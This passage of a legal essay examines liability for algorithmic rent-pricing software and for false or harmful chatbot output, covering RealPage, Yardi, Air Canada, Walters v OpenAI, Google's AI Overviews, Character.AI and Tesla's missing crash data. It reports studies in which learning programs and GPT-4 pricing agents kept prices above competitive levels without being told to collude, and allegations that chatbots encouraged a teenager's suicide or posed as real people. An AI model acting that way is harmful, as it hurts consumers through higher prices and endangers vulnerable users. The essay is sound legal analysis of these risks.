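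Yardi then made the same argument in Seattle (Dixon, 2025, *Yardi Looks To Calif. Win In Wash. Rent-Fixing Suit*). Judge Lasnik appears not to have ruled on it by early December 2026. In March he dismissed ten out-of-state defendants, but only because his court had no jurisdiction over them (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties*).

Source code is excellent evidence of whether a program combined private data, and *Mach* shows that reviewing it early can save years of litigation. But the code may not reveal an agreement between competitors. The Ninth Circuit observed in *Gibson* that competing hotels would break the law if they agreed to follow a program's recommendations, even non-binding ones. They could do that with a program that used only public prices, and its code would show nothing unlawful.

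The code can also mislead a court about what individual users knew. Suppose the code shows that a program combined its customers' private data, but the salespeople had told a small landlord that it used only public listings. The developer knew about the pooling, but a court could hardly find that the landlord had knowingly joined the others without further evidence, such as a contract term, a training session or an email. Few customers ever see the code, so the landlord's knowledge has to come from what people told it.

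### The RealPage settlements

RealPage is the largest American supplier of commercial software for setting apartment rents. Tenants began suing it and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. In December 2023 Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw, who was hearing the combined cases in federal court in Nashville, allowed the main claims to go ahead. He found it persuasive that each landlord had allegedly given RealPage its private data knowing that competitors would do the same. But he held that the rule of reason applied, partly because landlords could still depart from the recommended rents. Judge Lasnik later applied the per se rule to similar allegations about Yardi, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

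The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out its allegations that the landlords agreed to share sensitive data through two RealPage programs, and that using the programs as designed aligned their prices. The department said that both RealPage and the landlords knew this, and cited their references to "a rising tide" lifting all ships.

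The department also objected to rules inside the software that it called guardrails. RealPage used competitors' data to calculate a minimum and a maximum for each rent, and the software could recommend a rent above the maximum but not below the minimum. Another rule raised the recommended rent once a landlord had reached its target occupancy for a type of apartment. These rules are useful evidence of purpose, much like the cancellation rules in Coscia's trading program, because a program designed only to predict demand would have no obvious need to enforce the minimum more strictly than the maximum.

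In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement, which a judge approved in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Its main restrictions distinguish between training the models and running them to price a particular apartment:

| Subject | What RealPage may do |
|---|---|
| Running the software | Use the landlord's own data and public data, but not competitors' private data, with limited exceptions |
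| Training its models | Use private data at least 12 months old that does not come from an active lease |
| Geographic detail | Keep state-level variables in its three existing models, but use nothing narrower than national data in new ones |
| Limits on price changes | Apply them equally to rises and falls, with each landlord choosing its own limits |
| Automatic acceptance | Offer it only if each landlord sets its own conditions |

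The settlement treats a lease as inactive once the data is 16 months old, because only about 7% of American leases run for more than a year. An exception lets RealPage use another owner's data when a landlord lacks two years of its own records, but only if that data comes from a different metropolitan area. RealPage can't pay or pressure landlords to accept its prices. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department may inspect the source code.

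These terms indicate what worries the department, but they do not define what the law requires. The department said it chose them specifically for the rental industry. Year-old rents may reveal little about today's market, but year-old prices for a product that rarely changes might still help competitors coordinate.

RealPage admitted nothing, and the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) records that the parties consented "without trial or adjudication of any issue of fact or law". The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains a later proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the landlords.

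The tenants settled as well. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, gives the total as $359,925,000. The settlements cover people who rented from landlords licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The website says that the court had not decided who was right and that the defendants deny wrongdoing. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlements in October 2026. Approval meant that the court found the terms fair to the tenants. No court has found that RealPage or its customers broke competition law.

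### The California and New York laws of 2025

Two states changed their laws while these cases were under way. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", broadly a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends.

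The first of these prohibitions adds little, since the agreement would already have been illegal. The bill's change to court procedure may matter more. A plaintiff suing under California's competition statute must still allege a plausible agreement, but no longer has to allege facts tending to rule out that the defendants acted independently. That should help plaintiffs who know that prices rose and rivals shared a tool, but have not yet seen the defendants' emails. It would not have helped the plaintiffs in *Mach*, who lost on the evidence.

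New York's law applies only to housing and came into force in December 2025. It covers software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who sets rents on that advice is liable if it acts "knowingly or with reckless disregard". Tenants therefore have to prove that the landlord knew what the software was doing or ignored an obvious risk, but not that there was a separate understanding among landlords.

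Recklessness is a more suitable test for customers who never speak to one another. A landlord who has read about RealPage and buys a similar product without asking where its data comes from could well be reckless, while one whose supplier lied about the data probably is not. New York's law is also broader than the federal settlement because it covers historical data as well as current data. Software that trains on other landlords' year-old leases could comply with the settlement and still expose its users to liability in New York.

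### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Neither state has dealt directly with firms that use separate programs and share no private data, but whose prices rise anyway. Economists have shown in simulations that this can happen.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated two firms that set prices using a simple learning method called Q-learning. Each firm's program chose from 15 prices, received both firms' prices from the previous period, and learned by trial and error which choices earned most over time. The programs had no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate. The economists repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

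They measured the result with an index of profit:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit the programs earned, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition, and πᴹ is the profit if both firms acted as one monopolist. An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. If competing firms would earn 100 and a monopolist 200, an index of 0.85 means the programs earned 185. In most of the experiments with two firms, the index was between 0.7 and 0.9. It fell to about 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

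High prices alone might mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, so the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in response, and over the next several periods both returned to about where they had started. The price cut usually lost money overall, so the programs had learned something like the strategy of the two petrol stations.

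The experiments were very different from a real market. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down, demand was simple, and both firms used the same method. But some evidence from real prices is consistent with the experimental results. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and inferred from changes in pricing behaviour which ones had adopted algorithms. In places with two stations, profit margins rose by more than a quarter when both adopted algorithms, but not when only one did. The increase took about a year to appear, which fits the idea that the programs needed time to learn.

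Language models need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4, released in 2023, set prices for competing firms in a similar simulated market. In each period, each model received past prices, sales and profits and could write notes to use in later periods. The economists ran 21 trials of 300 periods with each of two prompts. Both prompts told the model to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion.

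Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts. They rose further when the prompt told the model not to undermine profitability than when it said that lower prices usually bring more sales. The models' notes often included concerns about starting a price war. In a future case, a firm may have chosen between two harmless-looking instructions after seeing which produced higher prices. Its test results could then be evidence that it expected the outcome, but still not that it had agreed on anything with a rival.

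### Keeping the program running

Suppose two hotels set their prices with different learning programs, and after a year both charge 20% more. One manager keeps using her program after her analyst tells her that whenever it cuts the price, the competitor's program follows, and then both prices climb back up.

There is a reasonable argument that an operator knows about a pattern in her software's behaviour once she has a report describing it. She can no longer claim that the behaviour was unexpected, and she can switch the software off. In Singapore, the judges in *Quoine* were willing to consider what the person running a trading program learned before a contract was made, and a negligence court would certainly do the same.

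A manager may know how her competitor is likely to react to a price, just as the owner of a petrol station does. It is lawful to have that knowledge and to use it when setting prices. To find an illegal agreement, a court would need evidence that she and her competitor had committed themselves to a common plan. The economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that, for this sort of reason, collusion by independent learning programs would not be illegal under existing American law. Banning such pricing would also be impractical, as Stephen Breyer argued in 1988 when he was an appeals judge, because a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' likely responses when it sets prices.

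The reply is right about present law, but Breyer's objection is weaker for software. A court could not remove a manager's expectation that a competitor will match her prices, but it could order her to delete a software rule that punishes price cuts. Harrington similarly proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties and testing for those properties directly. Such a test might work like the experiment in which Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut. Regulators would still have to distinguish punishment from ordinary price matching, which customers often like. That would be difficult when the program is a large model rather than a short list of rules.

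Until legislators adopt such a rule, the manager's position depends on how she learned of the pattern. If her own analyst noticed it, she can probably keep the program. If the software company tells each hotel that the other has the same product, has seen the same results and has decided to leave it on, the message starts to look like the letter to the film distributors.

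## When a company should expect its chatbot to be wrong

A company that puts a chatbot on its website can hardly claim to be surprised by a false answer, because anyone who has used one for long has seen it make mistakes. Lawsuits over chatbots are therefore mostly about how much that general knowledge proves. A company may expect one answer in a hundred to be false without knowing which one, and a plaintiff usually has to show why the company should have prevented the one that caused harm.

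### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it also linked to a page on the airline's site with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not consider requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the refund on 17 November, and was still arguing with the airline in February.

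In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss. Rivers found that the duty arose from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer.

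Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada's argument would probably fail in most places. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, for example, starts from the position that an AI system has no legal personality.

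Rivers dealt with the question of care briefly. Air Canada mainly argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. He concluded that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline seems to have offered no evidence of care, such as tests of the chatbot's answers or a routine for updating them. Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares, plus interest and fees.

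The case is a small-claims decision that does not bind any court, though people often cite it as a landmark on AI. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Rivers did not find that the chatbot used generative AI, because Air Canada told him nothing about how it worked. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older kind that picks from prepared answers. If so, somebody at the airline or a supplier had probably written the wrong answer or failed to update it, which is a much more ordinary kind of carelessness.

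Rivers also never asked whether Air Canada should have expected this error. He based his decision on the airline's duty to keep its own statements accurate. Moffatt could probably have proved foreseeability too, because the airline had published the correct rule and needed only to compare it with the chatbot's answer. On 8 February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem. The company then had actual knowledge of the error, so a customer who received the same answer in March would have had a much easier case.

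### The radio host and the invented lawsuit

The most important American ruling went the other way. On 3 May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT instead described a nonexistent lawsuit in which the group's founder accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group while serving as its treasurer. It also produced the text of a complaint. Walters had never been the treasurer, and nobody had accused him of anything. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made the story up.

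Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In Georgia, as elsewhere in the United States, a plaintiff in his position must prove that the publisher was at fault as well as that the statement was false. A private person must show at least negligence, while a public figure must show actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

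On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI on three independent grounds. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) summarises them as meaning, fault and damages.

To decide whether the output had a defamatory meaning, the judge asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood it. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and OpenAI had warned him repeatedly that its output could be wrong. ChatGPT's training data also ended before anyone filed the lawsuit he was asking about. The judge concluded that such a reader would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. She added that the output communicated no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it.

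The judge therefore gave OpenAI's disclaimers real weight, but the facts about the reader were also unusually favourable to the company. Someone who had no experience of chatbots, was not on the foundation's board and had no reason to doubt the answer might have believed it. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* calls the grounds narrow and lists harder situations, including users who do not know the risk, false statements that reach millions of people, and companies that ignore repeated warnings.

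Walters's lawyer argued that OpenAI was at fault because a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements", as the ABA Journal reported. Judge Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise OpenAI would have to pay for every false output, no matter how hard it had worked to prevent it, which would be strict liability. Lord Justice Diplock made a similar objection in *Doughty*.

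Nobody in the case could seriously dispute that false output was foreseeable, since OpenAI repeatedly warned people about it. Walters lost on negligence because he had not proved a breach. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge found no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done or how OpenAI had fallen short. Under the Hand formula, Walters had shown that P, the probability of harm, was above zero, but he had offered no evidence of B, the burden of a precaution that would have worked.

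To fill that gap, a technology law clinic at New York University had proposed asking whether Walters could name a design decision that would have prevented the statements about him, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. The clinic told the judge that general awareness of hallucinations, the industry's name for invented output, should not be enough for liability, because developers could then hardly offer such tools. Its proposal is close to the risk-utility test for products and seems better than either side's position, because it lets a plaintiff win without proving that anyone at the company knew of the particular falsehood, but still requires more than an error.

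Walters also cited OpenAI's warnings as evidence of actual malice, which he had to prove because the judge treated him as a public figure. In the *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), his lawyers wrote that it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was spreading false information. They pointed to the company's repeated disclaimers and a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". They compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by saying that it may not be true.

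Comparing a chatbot's operator to a gossip is useful, but a gossip, unlike the operator, knows which story she is telling and can keep it to herself. According to AEI, an American think tank, the judge found that nobody at OpenAI could have known that this particular output was probably false. The judge also accepted evidence from OpenAI's expert, which Walters had not tried to rebut, that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

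A smaller developer may find that last point harder to use. Goldman, a law professor, notes that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry's standard and so will nearly always meet it. A plaintiff with an expert might also have asked whether the whole industry was doing enough, as the Key Largo plaintiffs did about carmakers.

The third ground was damages. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss and was not seeking compensation for one, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

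### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

OpenAI benefited from having a single reader, who was sceptical. But Google puts AI-generated answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results, where many people see them without choosing to use a chatbot.

In January 2026 somebody searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps, invoices for phone calls that had never happened, and frequent changes of name. It also linked the publisher to companies with which it had no connection. The first source it cited, a law firm's article about one of those companies, did not mention the publisher.

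On 28 May 2026 the city's regional court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of these statements about the publisher and its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. This was an interim injunction, a temporary order that a court makes quickly before any full trial, and it included no damages.

Under the German Civil Code, a person whose rights are violated can demand that whoever is responsible stop, without proving fault. How much the defendant must have known depends on how directly it was involved. Google relied on a 2018 ruling by Germany's highest civil court that a search engine which merely lists other people's pages has to act only after it receives specific notice of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that nobody can expect a search engine to check the whole internet in advance.

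The Munich court held that it did not apply, because an overview is Google's own statement. Google's AI had summarised and assessed the results in its own words and under its own headings, and added advice on what customers should do. Above all, the overview contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) points out that the falsehood was ordinary and only the theory of liability was unusual.

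This reasoning makes foreseeability unnecessary for an injunction, but the court also discussed what Google could have known. It said Google could compare an overview with its source pages, automatically if necessary, without contacting their owners. The same comparison would have caught the Air Canada chatbot's mistake. A German plaintiff does have to prove fault to claim damages, and the publisher's best argument there would probably be that Google could have made this comparison.

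Google replied that sensible users can see the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check, but held that this does not normally excuse the person who made a false statement. German courts already apply that rule to newspaper headlines, since many people never read further. The overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to read every link anyway.

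The court left open whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a very similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the hearing, different text appeared, but the court still granted the order because Google had given no binding promise and its software might produce the old statements again.

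Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected claims against a search engine over AI summaries. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the judges thought users understand such summaries as information drawn from other people's websites, and declined to treat them as the operator's own commercial statements. Grünecker finds this view closer to how AI search works in practice. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two decisions do not strictly conflict.

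Each court can be right about a different kind of error. If an overview accurately summarises a false page, the operator looks much like an ordinary search engine. If the overview makes an accusation that no page contains, the statement can only be the operator's, and the Munich court noted that the victims would have no one else to sue.

Google told The Decoder that it designs its AI Overviews to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). It planned to appeal the Munich ruling (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). By late October, a second German court had also treated an AI answer as the platform's own speech (Forrester, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, 2026).

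### False search summaries in American courts

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says an AI Overview falsely told people that the state's attorney general was suing it. The attorney general had sued several other solar companies. Wolf River claims the false statement badly hurt its business, according to Landymore's *Solar Company Sues Google for Giving Damaging Information in AI Overviews*. If it can prove that customers believed the overview and went elsewhere, it will have a deceived reader and a resulting loss, both of which Walters lacked.

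Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) reports that Google had the case moved from state to federal court that year. Google said that mistakes can happen with any new technology and that it "acted quickly to fix it". But PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that a search on 11 November 2025 still produced the statement about the attorney general. If that is right, Google knew about this particular falsehood, and the suit no longer depends on the general point that AI makes mistakes.

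An Illinois case raises the same issue. James Keene, a former FBI informant whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that in May 2025 Google's overviews said he was serving a life sentence, and later that he had murdered three women. In September 2026 federal judge Thomas Durkin let part of his suit proceed. In October Keene filed a new complaint alleging that the false statements had continued until late September, long after he told Google about them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Mealey's reported that Google had argued in January, apparently in the same case, that because of its disclaimers ordinary users would not take the overviews as fact.

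In July, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss another defamation suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbot Bard spread false sexual assault accusations against him and linked him to a white supremacist. According to Claims Journal (2026), she called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law". Both rulings came at the pleading stage, so neither she nor Judge Durkin has found Google at fault.

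In the Munich, Minnesota and Illinois cases, the software seems to have attached information about one person or company to another with a similar name, trade or story. Forrester calls this mistake entity conflation. The overviews about Keene, for example, probably confused him with the prisoner he had informed on.

The pattern matters because, under *Hughes*, a defendant need only be able to foresee the kind of harm, not its details. "The AI may say something false" is too broad to be useful, and nobody could have predicted a false life sentence for Keene in particular. "The AI may accuse someone of what a similarly named party did" is specific enough to suggest a precaution, such as checking that the source of an accusation names the person accused. The more often Google has to correct this sort of error, the harder it becomes to call the next one unforeseeable.

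### Chatbots and injuries to users

A chatbot can also hurt the person using it. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had worked on the underlying technology. She alleged that Character Technologies had designed its chatbots to seem human and keep young people talking, without adequately protecting children.

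In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She applied the zone-of-risk rule from *McCain* to the negligence claim and held that, on the facts alleged, Character Technologies had created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing the app to the public and was in a position to control that risk. She did not have to decide at that stage whether anyone could have foreseen the death of the plaintiff's son.

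Garcia's complaint also alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier version of the founders' chatbot because of safety concerns, and that the founders had left to build it elsewhere. If a jury believed this, it would be evidence that the product's designers had heard the objections before launch. Walters had offered nothing similar about discussions among OpenAI's staff.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product, which would have ended the strict liability claims. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the alleged harm came from its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not where it came from the ideas or words in the conversations. This distinction will be hard to apply, since a chatbot harms people largely through what it tells them, but it does direct attention to decisions that humans made in advance, which are much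 easier to judge for foreseeability than any single reply. Judge Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

Causation would have been difficult to prove at trial, since American courts have often treated suicide as an intervening cause. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The ruling can still help plaintiffs survive a motion to dismiss, but the case settled without anyone proving what the company knew.

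A lawsuit against OpenAI more directly raises the question of what the operator knew. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm during the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility, answering that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he broke its terms of use, and that any harm resulted from misuse or unforeseeable use of the product.

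OpenAI will struggle to argue that such use was unforeseeable if it had built software to detect it. Tesla had a similar problem with a system that counted drivers' lapses of attention. Like McGee's logs, the flags are weaker proof that anyone at the company knew about the individual user. OpenAI's better arguments concern breach and causation. It can say that repeatedly advising him to seek help was a reasonable precaution, and his parents can answer that advice is not enough once a conversation has triggered hundreds of flags.

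### Comparing the evidence

Each type of evidence helps to answer a different question about what the company should have expected.

| Evidence | What it helps to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known error rate | How many false answers the company should have expected | Does not show which answers, or whether a remedy existed |
| Earlier complaint about the same statement | Actual knowledge from the day it arrived | The company may not be able to tell who is right |
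| Internal warning | What staff expected before the release | Plaintiffs rarely see it before the parties exchange documents |
| Disclaimer | That the company expected errors in general, and that the user had a reason for doubt | Users may not read it or may forget it |
| Proof that someone relied on the answer | That the answer caused the loss | Says little about what the company knew |

No court decided any of these cases on a measured error rate, which is surprising because the Hand formula requires one. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 50,000 questions a year about refunds. The shop checks 500 of the answers against its written policy and finds ten wrong, a rate of 2%. It should expect about 1,000 wrong answers a year. If one in 20 of these costs a customer $100, customers will lose about $5,000 a year. If making the chatbot quote the policy word for word would cost $2,000, the shop ought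 to do it.

The same calculation is harder for a general chatbot. OpenAI may know how often ChatGPT makes mistakes on a set of test questions, but not how often it invents a crime for a real person, or how many readers will believe it. There is also no single page to check every answer against. Air Canada's chatbot answered a narrow range of questions, and the airline already had the answers. This difference helps explain why Air Canada lost and OpenAI won, although the decisions give other reasons.

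A low error rate can also help the company, because it may show that its tests were careful. A company that never measured the rate cannot make that argument, and it may still face the claim that a careful company would have measured it.

A complaint usually helps a plaintiff more than an error rate does, because it identifies the false statement and who is at risk. It also makes the precaution much easier, since the company only has to correct one answer rather than improve the whole model. But complaints can be wrong too. Google told the Munich court that it could not tell from the complaint whether the publishers had any connection with the dubious companies. The court answered that Google could at least have looked at its own sources, none of which mentioned a connection.

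### Why a disclaimer helps both sides

A disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" gives the reader a reason to check an answer before relying on it, which can defeat a claim that depends on belief or reliance. It also shows that the company expected some answers to be false, so the company cannot later say it did not know its chatbot could be wrong.

OpenAI gained a great deal from the first effect and lost little from the second, because Judge Cason held that expecting errors in general is not negligence. A disclaimer will not always help a company this much. It is of little use once the company has received a complaint, because the company then knows of a specific error and the disclaimer warns only that errors are possible. It also means less if the rest of the product encourages trust. Google puts its overviews at the top of the page so that people don't have to read the links.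 Character.AI displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, but Garcia alleged that the chatbots presented themselves to her son as real people.

Who sees the warning also matters. In most claims a disclaimer can affect only the person who read it, and a stranger injured by someone else's use of a chatbot had no chance to read it. Defamation differs because the harm to a stranger depends on what the reader believes. Walters lost partly because Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, even though Walters had not seen them or agreed to anything.

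A general disclaimer that AI can be wrong proves very little about whether a company expected a particular error, because every developer now includes one. A notice telling customers not to rely on the chatbot for refund deadlines would be a much better warning, and Moffatt might have lost if Air Canada had displayed one. Like Tesla's manual, though, it would be an admission of a known weakness, and a tribunal could then ask why the airline had not corrected the answer.

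## Logs, missing data and legal presumptions

Mark Walters lost to OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. Defendants have most evidence of that kind, and a plaintiff who can't get it may lose a good claim. Courts can order a firm to hand it over, and can sometimes hold its absence against the firm. Some legislators have gone further and changed which side has to prove certain facts.

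### How plaintiffs get the evidence

American plaintiffs rely on discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand the other's documents and data and question its witnesses under oath. Emails, audits and incident reports are the best proof of what people at a firm expected. Source code can show what a program was able to do, as in the Yardi rent case, but it seldom shows what anyone expected it to do. Logs record what the system did at the time of the accident, and an expert usually has to interpret them to explain what happened.

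Federal judges admit an expert's opinion only if the expert is qualified, the method is reliable and the opinion would help the jury. In the Key Largo case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida accepted the opinions that Alan Moore based on the car's logs. Judge Bloom excluded his opinion that Tesla had trained its customers badly, although the plaintiffs said he had spoken to more than 50 owners who had received no training. Moore had not explained what the training should have covered or how it would have made the crash less likely.

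Many cars carry an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data from the last few seconds before a crash. These data mostly show what the driver did. A plaintiff who wants to find out what the driver-assistance software detected and planned needs other data, which perhaps only the carmaker can read.

### The missing Key Largo data

Electrek (2025), working from the trial transcript, reports that within about three minutes of the crash, McGee's car combined its camera video, event recorder data and other streams into one file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sent it to the company. Tesla's engineers can use a snapshot to make an augmented video showing what the software detected and where it planned to steer. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed receiving the file and that the car automatically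 marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, at a meeting arranged by one of Tesla's lawyers. A technician copied data from the computer behind the central screen. Riso later testified that the technician told him the data was corrupted. The snapshot was on the other computer, which ran Autopilot. The technician said he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence against it. Moore said that switching on that computer could have started software updates and put the snapshot at risk.

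The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla produced video from the forward camera and some logs. It searched its indexes for the car's identification numbers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. Tesla maintained this position through two court hearings in 2024.

That August the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the highway patrol, which had kept them for more than five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to check its contents. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected strongly, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to examine it. In October, working from a forensic copy, he found the snapshot within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received it.

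The plaintiffs asked Judge Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She ruled on the request three months before the trial, in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Press accounts often mix the accusations with her findings, so the table lists them separately.

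| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| Tesla had the snapshot from the night of the crash | Tesla admitted it, and the judge accepted it |
| Tesla wrongly told the plaintiffs that it did not | Undisputed, though Tesla called it an honest mistake |
| Somebody at Tesla probably deleted the copy in its central database | Testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team, reported by Thadani and Siddiqui |
| Tesla tried to destroy the data and misled the police | Alleged, but the judge found too little evidence of deliberate destruction or withholding |
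| Tesla was negligent in failing to find and produce the data | Found by the judge |

A judge can impose such a severe sanction only after finding that a party disobeyed an order wilfully or in bad faith, that this harmed the other side's case, and that a lesser penalty would not be enough. Judge Bloom found no bad faith. She also thought the plaintiffs' case had not suffered, because their experts had already used the data. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data. Electrek's description of a long campaign of deception reflects the plaintiffs' view, which the judge did not adopt.

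Her finding fits the evidence but doesn't explain why an outsider found in minutes what Tesla had failed to find for more than a year. If somebody had removed the index entries and left the files, by accident or otherwise, that would explain why Tesla's searches failed. Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, told the jury that the company would never have hidden the data because it was so helpful. But that is weak evidence about motive unless somebody at Tesla had looked at the file before it went missing.

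In the video that the jury saw, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also said that the logs showed the radar picking up the parked Tahoe from more than 350 feet, nearly four seconds away. Stopping from 62 miles per hour takes about 300 feet on a dry road, including a second and a half for the driver to react, so an alarm at 350 feet might have prevented the crash, but one at 170 feet could at best have made it less severe. Smith used the same video to argue that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time.

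The jurors also heard from Riso, and heard Smith concede, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did". Marquette University Law School mentions the suggestions that data was deleted while discussing the punitive award, but nobody knows how much weight the jurors gave them. In its request for a new trial, Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant. It had a fair point, because what it did with a file after the crash is poor evidence of what it knew about drivers beforehand. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla's dealings with the police supported punitive damages, but Judge Bloom did not rely on that argument when she let the claim go to trial.

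Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. If he is right, future plaintiffs will depend much more on Tesla's own searches.

### When a court may assume the worst

An adverse inference is an assumption that evidence a party lost, destroyed or withheld would have hurt that party's case. It can fill a gap in the proof of foreseeability, for example by letting a jury assume that missing test reports described the kind of accident that later happened. The plaintiff must still persuade the jury that the defendant should have expected the harm.

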